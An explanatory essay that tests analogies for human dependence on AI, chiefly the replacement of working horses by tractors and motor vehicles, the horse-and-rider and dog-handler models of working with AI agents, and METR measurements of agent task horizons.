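# Animals and earlier technologies as analogies for human dependence on AI

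## What is being compared, and how can an analogy be tested?

Artificial intelligence has no exact precedent, so people try to predict how much humans will depend on it by comparing it with things humans have depended on before. Some of these are working animals, such as draft horses, guide dogs and carrier pigeons. Others are machines and networks, such as the pocket calculator, the steam engine and the electric grid. Different comparisons lead to very different predictions.

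Someone who compares AI to a sheepdog expects a partnership with a person in charge. The dog runs faster than the shepherd and hears things he misses, but the shepherd gives the commands, and neither gathers the flock as well alone. Someone who compares AI to electricity expects society to rebuild itself around AI and be unable to go back easily. Electricity began as a novelty, and hospitals, shops and homes now cannot run without it. Someone who compares people to horses in 1910, a few decades before engines had taken over most of the horses' work, expects human labour to lose its market.

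The roles of people and AI change between these comparisons. With the sheepdog and electricity, AI takes the place of the animal or the tool, and people use it. With the horse, people take the animal's place and AI is the engine that replaced it. An argument from working animals can therefore comfort or alarm, depending on whether it compares AI or people to the animal.

The choice of comparison may also affect what governments do. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, AI law researcher Matthijs Maas describes five stages at which metaphors help shape a technology and the policy that follows it. He collects 55 analogies and sorts them into five categories by the aspect of AI that each one emphasizes (Making Science Public, 2025). The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* highlights some rival terms from his work: AI as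 a "critical strategic asset" or a "generally enabling technology", and as "our creation" or an "agent". Maas thinks none of these is strictly right or wrong, but an official who sees AI as a strategic asset has a reason to guard it, while one who sees it as an enabling technology has a reason to spread it. A literature review can document that people use different terms and fight over them, but it cannot establish how a given law would have read under another metaphor.

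Members of the public also reason with such analogies. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, studied the metaphors Americans use for AI because traditional survey questions capture views of a new technology poorly. People struggle to express nuanced views of something as complex as AI, especially when they have little experience of it, and a single metaphor can convey several ideas at once. Cheng and colleagues also say that perceptions of AI shape decisions about regulating it. This is plausible, since a voter who thinks of AI as a tool is unlikely to want the same law as one who thinks of it as a thief.

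### From likeness to argument

An analogy becomes an argument when someone draws a conclusion from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form. If two things are alike in certain known respects and one has a further feature, then the other plausibly has that feature too, or a similar one. The familiar case is the source and the less familiar one is the target. Gentner and Smith's *Analogical Reasoning* (2012) gives the example of comparing an electric circuit (the target) to a plumbing system (the source).

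Counting the likenesses is not a reliable way to judge such an argument. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, works in both directions, and, if it links A to B and B to C, also links A to C. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from these shared properties that congruent line segments do too.

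In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a way to see what has gone wrong. She set out an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Each row pairs similar features, such as the Earth's moon and the moons of Mars. Each column shows how one thing's own features are related, such as whether having a moon helps a planet support life. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they too orbit the sun, turn on an axis and, in several cases, have moons. These are all similarities between the columns. His argument feels thin because he had nothing in the Earth's column to connect moons and rotation with living things.

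Hesse required the relations down the column to be causal. She also required that no essential property of the source be known to be missing from the target. For instance, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. For Hesse, the comparison was ruled out once heat turned out not to be conserved as a fluid is.

Her conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attract the fluid. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this attraction. The guess was still reasonable, because so many properties went together, and he immediately called for an experiment to test it. A second difficulty, which matters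 more for AI, is that whether a property is essential, and so whether a difference in it matters, depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. A language model can therefore be analogous to a sheepdog even though the two look nothing alike. The analogy holds if an office worker, a language model and a pile of invoices are related to one another in the same way as a shepherd, a dog and a flock. In Gentner's structure-mapping theory, the best analogies match a whole system of connected relations.

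That explains well why some comparisons strike people as deep and others as puns, but it is less useful for deciding which ones to believe, because a closer match can make a weaker argument. For example, one could argue that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars is a better candidate than Mars today.

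Paul Bartha, whose account dates from 2010, begins with the columns. He demands a clear connection, within the source, between the features that the two cases share and the feature that someone wants to carry over. He calls this the prior association. He then demands some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference in the way. Together with Hesse's point about causes, this comes down to a test in three steps:

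1. Find what produced the outcome in the source.
2. Check whether that cause is present in the target.
3. Look for a disanalogy, meaning a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion, and ask whether it would block the outcome.

A conclusion that passes all three tests is worth taking seriously, though passing doesn't show that it is likely. One that fails may still be true, but it needs support from something other than the analogy.

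Courts reason in much this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The harm was foreseeable, and the customer had had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repairs made a lift collapse. Another refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane. Lifts and cranes are both hoisting machines, but the crane case was decided differently because the workman could examine the crane and knew of its defects.

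Someone might conclude from the electricity comparison that an AI agent will do any office task it is given, just as a socket will run anything plugged into it. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, with little human direction.) Electricity could serve every appliance largely because it was uniform. A socket delivers the same voltage to a lamp as to a drill, and the makers of both can count on that.

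An AI agent is general in one sense, since the same model will attempt nearly anything, but its reliability varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. Working alone, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (the long computations in which a model learns), 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve a finished model to its users. The argument therefore fails at the second step, at least for now, because agents are not uniformly reliable.

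The rest of the electricity comparison is unaffected. The argument that a supply failure would stop many users at once relies on a different cause, a shared source, so anyone making it has to repeat the steps. It makes little sense to ask only whether AI "is like" electricity.

### AI systems at the end of 2026

Using the test requires some knowledge of the target. Most of the current debate is about large language models, programs that companies train on enormous quantities of text, and then on tasks with checkable answers, until they can write prose, computer code and much else on request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's flagship model in September 2026, gives examples of what an agent can do, including filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, and installing and testing software. A successor followed on 17 November. According to IBTimes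 UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI designed it for projects such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo. In a test built on real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI reports that the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, which may or may not be good enough, depending on how serious a wrong figure would be.

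The best-known measure for AI agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it should complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure. It reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months.

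In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR gave only a lower bound because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or longer, so the suite has few tasks that a strong model is likely to fail.

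METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but that models did worse at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When asked to design new evaluations for AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

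METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

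The larger worry is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. On real in-house tasks, agents reached 80% only on jobs of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, and Naam had adjusted the OpenAI figure in the agents' favour. Part of the gap comes from how the tasks were timed. METR timed generally skilled programmers, but a specialist in the field may finish the same job as much as ten times faster, so the job counts as a shorter one inside the company. Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain, and he seems to be right. OpenAI is more optimistic, and reports that success on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in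 October. Both can be true, because an agent that completes about half of its long tasks is very helpful when the user can check the results, but hazardous otherwise.

AI, the target of the analogy, is also changing, and outsiders cannot see all of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly thanks to AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. An analogy is weaker when either side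 of it is poorly understood, and much of what is unknown here is about the present state of AI.

### What dependence means

Dependence is how much a person, a firm or a society would lose without access to something, given the available substitutes and the time needed to switch to them. How heavily something is used is a poor measure of dependence. Someone who uses a calculator every few minutes loses almost nothing when it breaks, because there is another one nearby. A person with type 1 diabetes takes only a moment to inject insulin but cannot live without it.

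OpenAI has published figures relevant to both use and dependence. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. The company also asked researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers come much closer to measuring dependence, but the questions were hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that sells the product.

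A person may rely on a tool for a skill or for a livelihood. A driver who always follows a satellite navigator may lose the ability to find the way, or may never acquire it. Recovering a lost skill is easier than learning it for the first time, because practice can bring back what someone once knew. A taxi driver who relies on a booking app for work may know every street and still have no income on the day the booking company closes the account. The driver would then need another employer or another trade, and finding one can take years.

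When a whole society's infrastructure depends on something, individuals have almost no choice about relying on it. Although a household can buy a generator, a city cannot keep a second electric grid in reserve. How easily a society can go back depends on what people have dismantled in the meantime. A bank that has closed its branches and let its clerks go cannot return to paper in a week, even if it has kept the forms.

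Institutions also depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people leverage over much larger institutions, because they can refuse to work, buy or serve. Dependence can therefore be mutual, and one side's dependence can change without the other's changing. A carter needed his horse for haulage, and the horse needed the carter for feed. When engines took over haulage, the carter no longer needed the horse, but the horse still depended on him for feed.

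The same distinction applies inside an AI laboratory. When OpenAI describes humans as still central to AI development, it is describing how much the company needs its researchers. The survey answer about headcount concerns both that need and the need for agents, since a team that would give up 40% of its members to keep its agents is weighing one against the other.

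## How did people depend on working animals, and how did that dependence end?

Arguments that compare AI, or people, with working animals draw mostly on the history of the horse, and some of the fullest figures come from American farms. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates that a mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year for its feed in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Between 1880 and 1920, draft animals ate the output of roughly 27% of harvested American cropland, with 22% going to those on farms and 5% to those in cities and mines.

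The land used to grow feed for horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915, and farm horses and mules grazed roughly another 80 million acres of pasture. Even in 1944, when tractors already supplied most of the power on farms, people spent 792 million hours looking after horses, a year's work for almost 400,000 people. This land and labor went to upkeep, meaning what it takes to keep a worker, human or animal, alive and able to work. Farmers had to provide most of it even in winter, because idle horses still needed feed.

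### The horse influenza of 1872

In the autumn of 1872, influenza made most of the horses in a city ill within days of each other, so a carter could not solve the problem by hiring or buying another horse, as he could when one went lame. The disease appeared near Toronto around the start of October, reached New York and Boston before the end of the month, and reached the Pacific coast the following year. Usually only one or two in a hundred horses died, but a sick horse needed rest, and an owner who put it back to work too soon could kill it.

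Streetcar companies cut or stopped their services because the horses that pulled the cars had influenza. Coal and food deliveries slowed or stopped. Freight that arrived by train piled up at the stations because horses normally carted it away. People walked, pulled carts themselves and brought oxen into the streets.

When fire broke out in central Boston on 9 November, influenza had left the city short of horses, so men hauled the fire engines by hand. The fire destroyed much of the business district, but the city's inquiry found that the lack of horses had delayed the engines by only a few minutes. The fire department had seen the danger and hired extra men to pull them.

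In any one city the worst was over within a few weeks, because the horses recovered and nothing had to be rebuilt. But the episode shows that judging dependence one user at a time can be misleading. The horses of a city belonged to thousands of owners and lived in separate stables, which protected the city well against lameness or a stable fire, but not against an infection that nearly every horse could catch. This was a correlated failure, in which many users fail at the same time because they rely on the same system, as in a power cut.

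Americans kept relying on horses after the influenza because nothing else could yet do most of the work horses did. According to the 1959 Census of Agriculture's table *Horses and Mules*, the number of horses and mules on farms more than doubled between 1870 and 1890, from 8.3 million to 17.5 million. Railways also expanded rapidly during those years.

### Why railways needed horses and motor vehicles did not

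Long before the tractor, people expected canals to make many horses redundant, but England kept at least as many horses as before. Its great age of canal building began around 1750. A horse towing a boat could move about fifty times as much weight as a horse pulling a cart, so the same amount of freight needed far fewer horses. But canals made transport so much cheaper that merchants sent far more goods. It is hard to establish whether traffic along the canal routes grew enough to employ more horses there than before.

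Railways were a more serious threat because a locomotive needs no horses. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. The railway between the two cities opened that September, and by 1833 only one coach was left. A coach owner predicted "annihilation" in 1831, and he was right about coaches that competed directly with a railway.

Railways increased the overall demand for horses, because passengers and freight still had to get from the station to a house, shop or warehouse. The more the trains carried, the more of these short journeys horses made. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

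Economists call a technology a substitute if it does a worker's task and a complement if it makes the worker's labour more valuable. The locomotive was a substitute for the coach horse but a complement to the cart horse, and the second effect was larger. The number of horses and mules on American farms rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 25.2 million in 1920. The human population grew about as fast, so despite eighty years of railways and steam engines, there was roughly one animal for every four people in both years.

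Unlike railway engines, internal combustion engines were small enough to use on roads. A motor lorry could carry goods between towns and deliver them to the shop door, so horses were no longer needed for the last part of the journey. As with the railways, cheaper transport led people to move more goods, but this time engines carried the extra goods too.

The number of horses in American cities fell quickly. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million horses off the farm in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

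### How the tractor took over the farm

Tractors took about four decades to replace horses on farms, probably because horses did many different jobs and early tractors could do only a few of them. The gasoline tractors of the 1900s were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough and harrow open ground, and drive a stationary machine with a belt from the engine. But they could not weed between the rows of a growing crop without crushing the plants, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses for that.

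Manufacturers dealt with these limits one by one. The Bull of 1913 was the first truly small and agile tractor, and Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced one. In January 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first tractor that could work among growing row crops. It also had a power take-off, which transfers engine power to the machine the tractor is towing.

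Allis-Chalmers introduced pneumatic tyres on its new tractor models in 1932. The tyres reduced vibration, so tractors lasted longer, and in some uses they made tractors as much as 50% more efficient at pulling. They also made tractors better at hauling loads and let them move between scattered fields, jobs that horses had done. The Ferguson hitch and hydraulic system then made tractors much better at handling implements. Smaller improvements, such as better air filters, also mattered. The agricultural engineer Roy Bainer, who had used early tractors as a young man, recalled that before air filters improved, his machines lost power and needed a valve job within a year.

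Farmers quickly adopted better tractor designs. General-purpose tractors like the Farmall rose from 38% of tractor sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940. Within six years of the first pneumatic tyres, 95% of new American tractors had them. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

Olmstead and Rhode also tried to measure why tractors spread, using figures for each state between 1920 and 1959. Tractors and fuel became cheaper relative to farm wages, which explains about 22% of the growth in their measure of adoption. Growth in farm size explains about 8%, though farms also grew because of tractors, since farmers who bought one often took on more land to make it pay. They attribute most of the rest to the passing of time, which covers both better machines and farmers' growing knowledge of them, and their model cannot separate the two. They know of no direct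 measurement of what the design improvements were worth, so the case for the improvements' importance rests largely on engineers' testimony and on how fast farmers bought the improved machines, which is reasonable but imprecise evidence.

The table sets the census counts of horses and mules beside Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of the tractor's share of farm horsepower.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
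|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 10.8% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40.0% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 64.8% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 87.7% |
| 1960 | 3.0 million (1959) | 96.6% |

The tractor's share grew partly because farms had much more power in total. Between 1910 and 1960, their horsepower rose more than four and a half times, while the area of cropland harvested hardly changed. The figures also measure capacity, so they count idle tractors in full.

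Most farms changed later than the totals suggest. In 1940, when tractors supplied nearly two-thirds of the horsepower, 53% of farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Another 19% had both and fewer than 5% had only tractors, so four out of five farms with a tractor still kept animals. By 1954, 38% of farms had only tractors and 17% had only animals.

### Why the herd outlasted the decision to replace it

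The overlap between horses and tractors was long partly because early tractors could not do everything, and partly because tractors made horses cheaper to buy and feed. As farmers and hauliers gave up their horses, the price of a horse fell. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half as much as in 1915. Land that had grown feed for horses could also grow other crops, which lowered crop prices in general, including the price of feed.

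These effects reached even places with few tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet the price of horses there had halved in five years. In California, Caterpillar dealers accepted horses as part-payment for tractors and shipped the horses to the South to reduce the local supply. Southern farmers could therefore buy horses cheaply just as the first tractors suited to cotton appeared, which gave them a reason to delay buying a tractor.

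Earlier historians had compared the cost of farming with horses and with tractors, found little difference, and had trouble explaining why tractors replaced horses. Olmstead and Rhode think the small difference shows only that the market for horses was working, because the price of an existing horse fell until using it cost about as much as using a tractor. They argue that people's willingness to pay to raise new horses is a far better indicator of which technology was winning.

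The horse can be treated as durable capital. An owner may keep using an old machine for years after it has stopped being worth replacing, because the money has already been spent, and the same applied to horses. The number of horses on farms in a given year reflected decisions breeders had made over the previous ten or fifteen years.

Suppose a region has 150,000 horses and each lives for 15 years. Breeders must raise 10,000 foals a year to keep the number steady. If they lose confidence and raise only 5,000, they have halved their investment, but the herd shrinks by only about 3% in the first year, so someone counting horses would barely notice.

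To find out when breeders lost confidence, Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a mature horse with the cost of raising a colt. Economists use a similar ratio, called Tobin's q, for factories and machines. Building new equipment pays only when the ratio is above one, because below that it is cheaper to buy what already exists. Olmstead and Rhode estimated the cost of raising a colt from a 1912 government survey and adjusted it for later changes in the prices of grain, hay, labour and land.

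The ratio and the rate of breeding both fell sharply in the early 1920s. A permanent 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by roughly 7 to 9% over about three years. Many breeders left the business. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of its level a decade earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned in its yearbook that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the herd.

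As fewer young animals joined the herd, the average age of a horse or mule rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30% of the horsepower that farmers were adding, except in the worst years of the Depression, but they still supplied 60% of the horsepower on farms in 1930. The two figures measure a tractor's power in different ways, but Olmstead and Rhode say this makes little difference to the comparison.

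The evidence for their argument is strong, because prices, registrations and the animals' ages all point to the same decade. It also changes the usual account of how horses disappeared. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the animals that left farms in 1940, but 49% in 1956, when most of the meat went into dog and cat food. In the earlier decades, many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of affection, and did not replace them when they died.

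America still has seven million horses, according to Freakonomics Radio's *The Ultimate Dance Partner*, but they no longer do the work that once made people depend on them. A government survey counted 5.3 million horses in 1999, and owners kept almost all of them for recreation.

### Was the end sudden?

In 2025 Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a short essay, "Horses", which uses this history as a warning about human jobs. He argues that engines improved steadily but matched horses suddenly. As evidence, he says that 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

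The farm counts do not support that figure. Csorba, an economist at the Department of Agriculture, gives 19.1 million horses and mules in 1930 and 7.8 million in 1950, a fall of 59%. The census figures show a fall of 60%. Towns had too few horses left by 1930 to account for the difference.

Jones's chart shows horses per person, which falls faster than the number of horses because the population was growing. Even so, dividing the census counts by the population gives a fall of only about 67% between 1930 and 1950. Elsewhere in the essay he says that 93% of the horses disappeared, and the same calculation gives 93% for 1920 to 1959. His percentages are about right for horses per person, but the decline took forty years, not twenty.

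His claim that the change was sudden fits the cities better. The number of horses off the farm fell by 89% between 1910 and 1925, mostly in the last five years. Most city horses pulled loads along streets, so a vehicle that could do this one job well could replace nearly all of them. Farm horses ploughed, cultivated, mowed and hauled, and tractors had to be improved separately for each job, so there was no single moment when they became equivalent to farm horses. Breeders were already producing far fewer horses before a tractor could weed a field of corn.

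Even on farms, the work that horses did fell faster than the number of horses. Csorba's figures for planting machines, multiplied by the average area each one covered, imply that horses planted about 124 million acres of corn, cotton and similar crops in 1941 and 11 million in 1956, a fall of 91%. This estimate is rough because Csorba assumed that farms with tractors used them for all their planting and that farms without tractors used animals. Mowing with horses fell even more steeply. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules did so fewer than ten days a year.

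Jones is therefore right that steady technical progress can leave demand for a worker intact for a long time and then destroy most of it within a couple of decades. The number of horses doesn't show well when this happened, because it fell years after breeders had given up and fell more slowly than the amount of work horses did. Whether human workers could be displaced in the same way depends on much more than the speed of the change.

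### From feed to fuel

Farmers who replaced their horses with tractors had to buy fuel and new machines from companies, whereas before they could grow their own feed and breed their own replacement horses. The Horse Association of America, which campaigned against the tractor, blamed this loss of self-sufficiency for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s.

Olmstead and Rhode consider the cost of tractors modest. In 1955 American farmers spent about $2.2 billion on them, of which $1.1 billion went on fuel and lubrication, $0.7 billion on new machines and $0.4 billion on repairs. This was about 6% of their combined farming and living expenses. With a tractor, a family could finish its ploughing or harvest on time without hired hands, who were scarce in much of the country, so farmers came to depend less on labourers and more on oil companies.

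Farmers had also been less self-sufficient than the Horse Association suggested. In 1920, 73% of farms had horses but only 1.5% had a stallion. Since at least 1910, farms along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts had bred too few animals to replace their own, and they depended on Missouri and neighbouring states for the rest.

Still, a farmer who cannot plough or plant on time for lack of fuel may lose much of a year's income, even if fuel is a small share of spending. By the 1950s, going back to horses would also have been very difficult. A colt takes about three years to raise, and the land that had once fed horses was now growing food for sale. To work the nation's cropland with animals as in 1910, farmers would have needed about 20.7 million horses and mules of working age, but in 1959 they had fewer than 3 million of any age.

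Farmers who bought tractors also had fewer sellers to choose from than those who bought horses. Breeders raised horses in every state. As many as 186 firms made tractors in 1921, but by 1929 International Harvester had 60% of the market for wheeled tractors and Deere had 21%. When prices collapsed across the economy between 1929 and 1933, the price of a tractor hardly changed, so tractors became more expensive in real terms while farmers' incomes fell.

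The people who left farming were hurt most. Land that no longer had to feed horses produced more food for the market. Olmstead and Rhode think this almost certainly depressed crop and livestock prices and contributed to the farm troubles of the 1920s and 1930s. They estimate that by 1960 the tractor had reduced the need for farm labour by the equivalent of 1.7 million workers, about 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Without it there would have been at least 956,000 more farms. Better opportunities in other industries also drew many of these people away, so not all of them were forced out.

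Some of the farmers who stayed gave up owning any source of power. In 1954 about a quarter of American farms had neither a tractor nor a horse or mule. Many of these farmers probably hired a contractor or a neighbour with a tractor, and so had to wait their turn when the ground was ready to plough.

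## Is working with an AI system like working with a trained animal?

A farmer who replaced his horses with an ordinary tractor gained power but lost helpers that would walk round a hole even if he failed to notice it. AI agents and self-driving vehicles bring back some of the horse's independence, so several researchers have proposed trained animals as a model for working with them.

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, compares robots with animals in her book *The New Breed* (2021). In Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), an interview about the book, she argues that people expect robots to replace them because they keep comparing robots with humans. She thinks animals are a better comparison because their intelligence, like that of robots, is very unlike ours. Oxen pulled ploughs, horses let people travel in new ways, and pigeons delivered mail. The psychologist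 B. F. Skinner also worked on using pigeons to guide missiles, though the project was unsuccessful.

These animals supplied something that people lacked. Darling wants designers to use robots in the same way, instead of making them copy skills that people already have. Elon Musk tried to automate a Tesla factory, failed, and later admitted that he had underrated humans. Darling says that an assembly-line worker who sees a screw fall will pick it up, whereas a robot can't deal with the problem.

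Her claim that robots had very specialised intelligence and could not completely take over anyone's job was more plausible in 2021 than it is now. A language model will attempt nearly any office task, so its abilities overlap with an office worker's far more than an ox's do with a ploughman's. Agents are still worse at judgment than at coding, but judgment is something people exercise too, and companies are trying to remove this weakness.

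Darling's other claim is about what people should choose to build, and it doesn't depend on how capable the machines are. She gives the example of PARO, a robot seal that responds to touch. Nursing homes use it to calm people with dementia, and she thinks it works well where a live therapy animal would be impractical. She concedes that a home might also leave a patient alone with the seal to save on staff. The manager decides whether the same robot adds to human care or replaces it.

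An animal that is a true partner to one worker can still put others out of work. An ox helps the ploughman, but it also does work that a line of labourers would otherwise do with hoes. A good partnership between one worker and one animal therefore doesn't determine how many workers the farm will employ.

### Loose rein and tight rein

Engineers had a more practical reason to think about horses. By the end of the twentieth century, an airliner could fly most of its route automatically while the pilots entered instructions and watched the displays. When the automation changed modes, the pilots often didn't know why. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams et al., 2003) quotes a question pilots commonly asked: "What is it doing now?" Pilots who only supervised were slow to notice problems and badly prepared to step in, even if they hadn't lost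 any flying skill.

Flemisch and colleagues, most of them at NASA, imagine a cyclist riding through a crowded park, late for an appointment. He doesn't know the way and has to stop to read the map, because he can't read and steer at once. He sees a policeman on a horse moving easily through the crowd. The policeman can look around and attend to other people because the horse avoids the trees and the people in its way.

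A rider can hold the horse on a tight rein and direct its movements closely, or give it a loose rein and attend to something else. Native American hunters rode on a loose rein while shooting buffalo, as cowboys did while roping cattle. Even on a loose rein, the rider feels through the seat and reins what the horse is doing. If the horse is unsure where to go, it may slow down, and the rider notices without looking.

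Flemisch and colleagues wanted a vehicle that behaved like this. They suggested a control stick that pushes back against the driver's hand, so that the driver can feel which way the automation is steering and take over by gripping harder. In a conventional aircraft, either the pilot or the automation controls a given movement, but in their design the driver and the automation would control it together. The vehicle would slow down or stop when the automation had low confidence about what to do. They thought it should be able to handle a limited range of situations that matter for safety, since horses carry people over dangerous ground without anything like human intelligence.

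Their paper proposes a design but does not test it. They acknowledge that horses need watching, that riding takes a lot of training, and that nobody wants a temperamental car. Engineers in Germany and the United States later built prototypes with force-feedback controls and tried them in driving simulators.

AI agents can also be kept on a tight rein, asking permission before every step, or on a loose one, working alone for hours. But the user of an office agent is closer to the airline pilot than to the policeman, because he can't feel what the agent is doing as a rider feels a horse. He learns that it hesitated or changed its plan only if he reads a record of what it did, and he gave it the job so that he could do something else.

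*What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions* (Jarrahi and Ahalt, 2024) extends the comparison to offices and hospitals. Horses see clearly along the horizon but poorly above and below it, and they react quickly to danger. People have sharper focus and can plan. Together they do things neither does alone, such as the 27-foot jumps trained horses make under a rider. Similarly, a program can mark suspicious areas on a medical scan while a radiologist makes the diagnosis.

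Trust between horse and rider depends on each being able to predict the other. Jarrahi and Ahalt admit that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT don't fit this description well, because they are opaque and perform inconsistently. They suggest narrower models trained on good data from a single field. That is a large concession, because most of the current debate is about general-purpose systems. Their article is purely conceptual, so it offers no evidence that teams modelled on horse and rider do better than others.

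### What a handler has to know

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, offers the most developed version of the analogy. He focuses on medicine and especially war, where mistakes quickly kill people. An AI system in these settings has to adapt to its surroundings with incomplete information, so it will never be wholly predictable. Wood therefore thinks it is risky, and perhaps negligent, to treat it as a tool like a hammer. He argues that the person in charge should think of himself as a handler, like a soldier who works with a combat dog.

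Other writers have compared military AI to child soldiers, or to centaurs, the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth. Wood rejects the comparison to child soldiers because of its moral horror, and because children under the stress of war are far less predictable than any weapon an army could lawfully use. The centaur suggests that human and machine have fused. This hides the main danger, which is that an autonomous weapon, like a dog, may do something its operator neither ordered nor wanted.

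He then asks what it means to trust such a system. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how people use words for trust and found that these words fall into two groups. Performance trust is the belief that someone or something is capable and reliable, while moral trust is the belief that it is sincere and ethical. An AI system that finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them every time earns performance trust. But it deserves no moral trust if it ignores nearby civilians, and a system that holds back more often may be better.

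Trust also depends on the task. A regular army unit might trust a highly lethal drone that a peacekeeping force would consider useless or even harmful. Asking whether an AI system is "trustworthy" without specifying the task is therefore unhelpful, though common in official documents.

Wood thinks neither kind of trust requires the handler to know how the system works inside. People trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. A dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows much more about why dogs behave as they do. The handler needs familiarity, a practised sense of when the system is likely to go wrong. Jarrahi and Ahalt disagree, and think users must have some understanding of how an AI system reaches its decisions.

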